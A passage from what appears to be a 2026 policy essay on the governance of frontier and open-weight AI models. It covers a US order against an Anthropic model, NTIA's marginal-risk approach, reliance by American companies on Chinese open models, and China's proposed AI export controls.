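3. how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and
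4. how easily other people could find it.

The first criterion is the same as marginal risk. A scale like this would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides disagreed over whether the same report described a cyber weapon or routine defensive work.

The model's underlying abilities did not change, at least by Anthropic's account, and a universal jailbreak remained possible. If officials feared those abilities, the 18 days did little to reduce the danger. A deadline for fixing the one bypass would have been much less disruptive than a shutdown if that was all they feared. Supporters of the order can answer that Anthropic had refused to act until the government forced it to. But Wingrove and Metz reported that it was unclear which steps had satisfied the government, so outsiders can't tell whether the order achieved its purpose.

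The government has not made its standard public since then. In early August it reportedly finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In October it was still unknown which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). An allied government therefore can't judge how likely it is to lose access again.

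### Open-weight models

Anthropic could switch off Fable because it ran on computers the company controlled, but the developer of an open-weight model can't switch it off once people have downloaded it. In 2023 the French company Mistral released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass copies directly to one another, so there was no central copy to take down.

The main official American study of the problem is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June 2026 order. The study explains that once developers publish a model's parameters, users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered version. They can also run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they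 do. But that privacy is valuable to hospitals and banks that don't want to send their data to an AI company, and open models also let people with little money take part in research.

NTIA recommended judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. In July 2024 it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to be ready to act and to monitor the risks, in particular by measuring how long open models take to match closed ones. That lag is roughly what Toner calls an adaptation buffer, the time available to build defences.

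NTIA acknowledged that this advice has a weakness, because evidence of danger might appear only after developers had built or released a dangerous model. Waiting is safe only if the government can still act when the evidence arrives. The government can restrict access to an open-weight model only before the developer publishes the weights.

### What has changed since 2024

Mythos Preview and the open-weight GLM-5.3 have provided much of the evidence of danger that was missing in 2024, but an American restriction could now achieve less. NTIA's examples of developers were Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, none of them Chinese. Today the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and they would remain available to everyone under a ban on publishing American ones.

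Federal restrictions on open-weight models might not survive in court. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate these models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

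American companies have also come to depend on Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this trend, covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Start-ups and large companies are adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. It calls the trend a security risk and warns that removing the models later would take years. It recommends keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

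The House report concerns the danger that American systems will come to rely on a rival's software, which may have hidden faults, whereas the June order concerned the danger that a rival would gain a capability. Barring an American company from using a Chinese model would not stop an attacker from downloading it. A ban limited to sensitive systems makes sense, because a hidden fault would do the most damage there and most companies could keep using cheap Chinese models. The case for a general ban is weaker, at least until American developers offer substitutes that are about as good.

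Some officials have suggested going further and restricting Chinese open models, in retaliation for Chinese developers' alleged copying of American models' abilities, Tech Policy Press reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions, according to an essay in Lawfare. The Tech Policy Press article agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should have a duty to reduce foreseeable risks. An American rule could impose that duty on American developers, but it would be harder to enforce against a company in Beijing that gives its model away.

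### Where China proposes to draw the line

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or published papers. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

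China's proposal is almost the reverse of the June order. The United States restricted foreigners' use of models that never left Anthropic's control, while China proposes to restrict the transfer of models but not their remote use. China's approach avoids nationality checks and doesn't cut off foreign customers, but it relies on the company running the model to notice and stop an attacker. Exempting what is already public also makes sense, since no licence rule could withdraw it from circulation.

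The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that developers would still need some form of approval for new releases. If so, Beijing could stop a dangerous model before publication, when a restriction still works. As long as the leading open-weight models are Chinese, that could do more to keep hacking abilities from spreading than any restriction Washington places on its own companies. It is uncertain whether Beijing would use the power that way, because the commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims but also said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.
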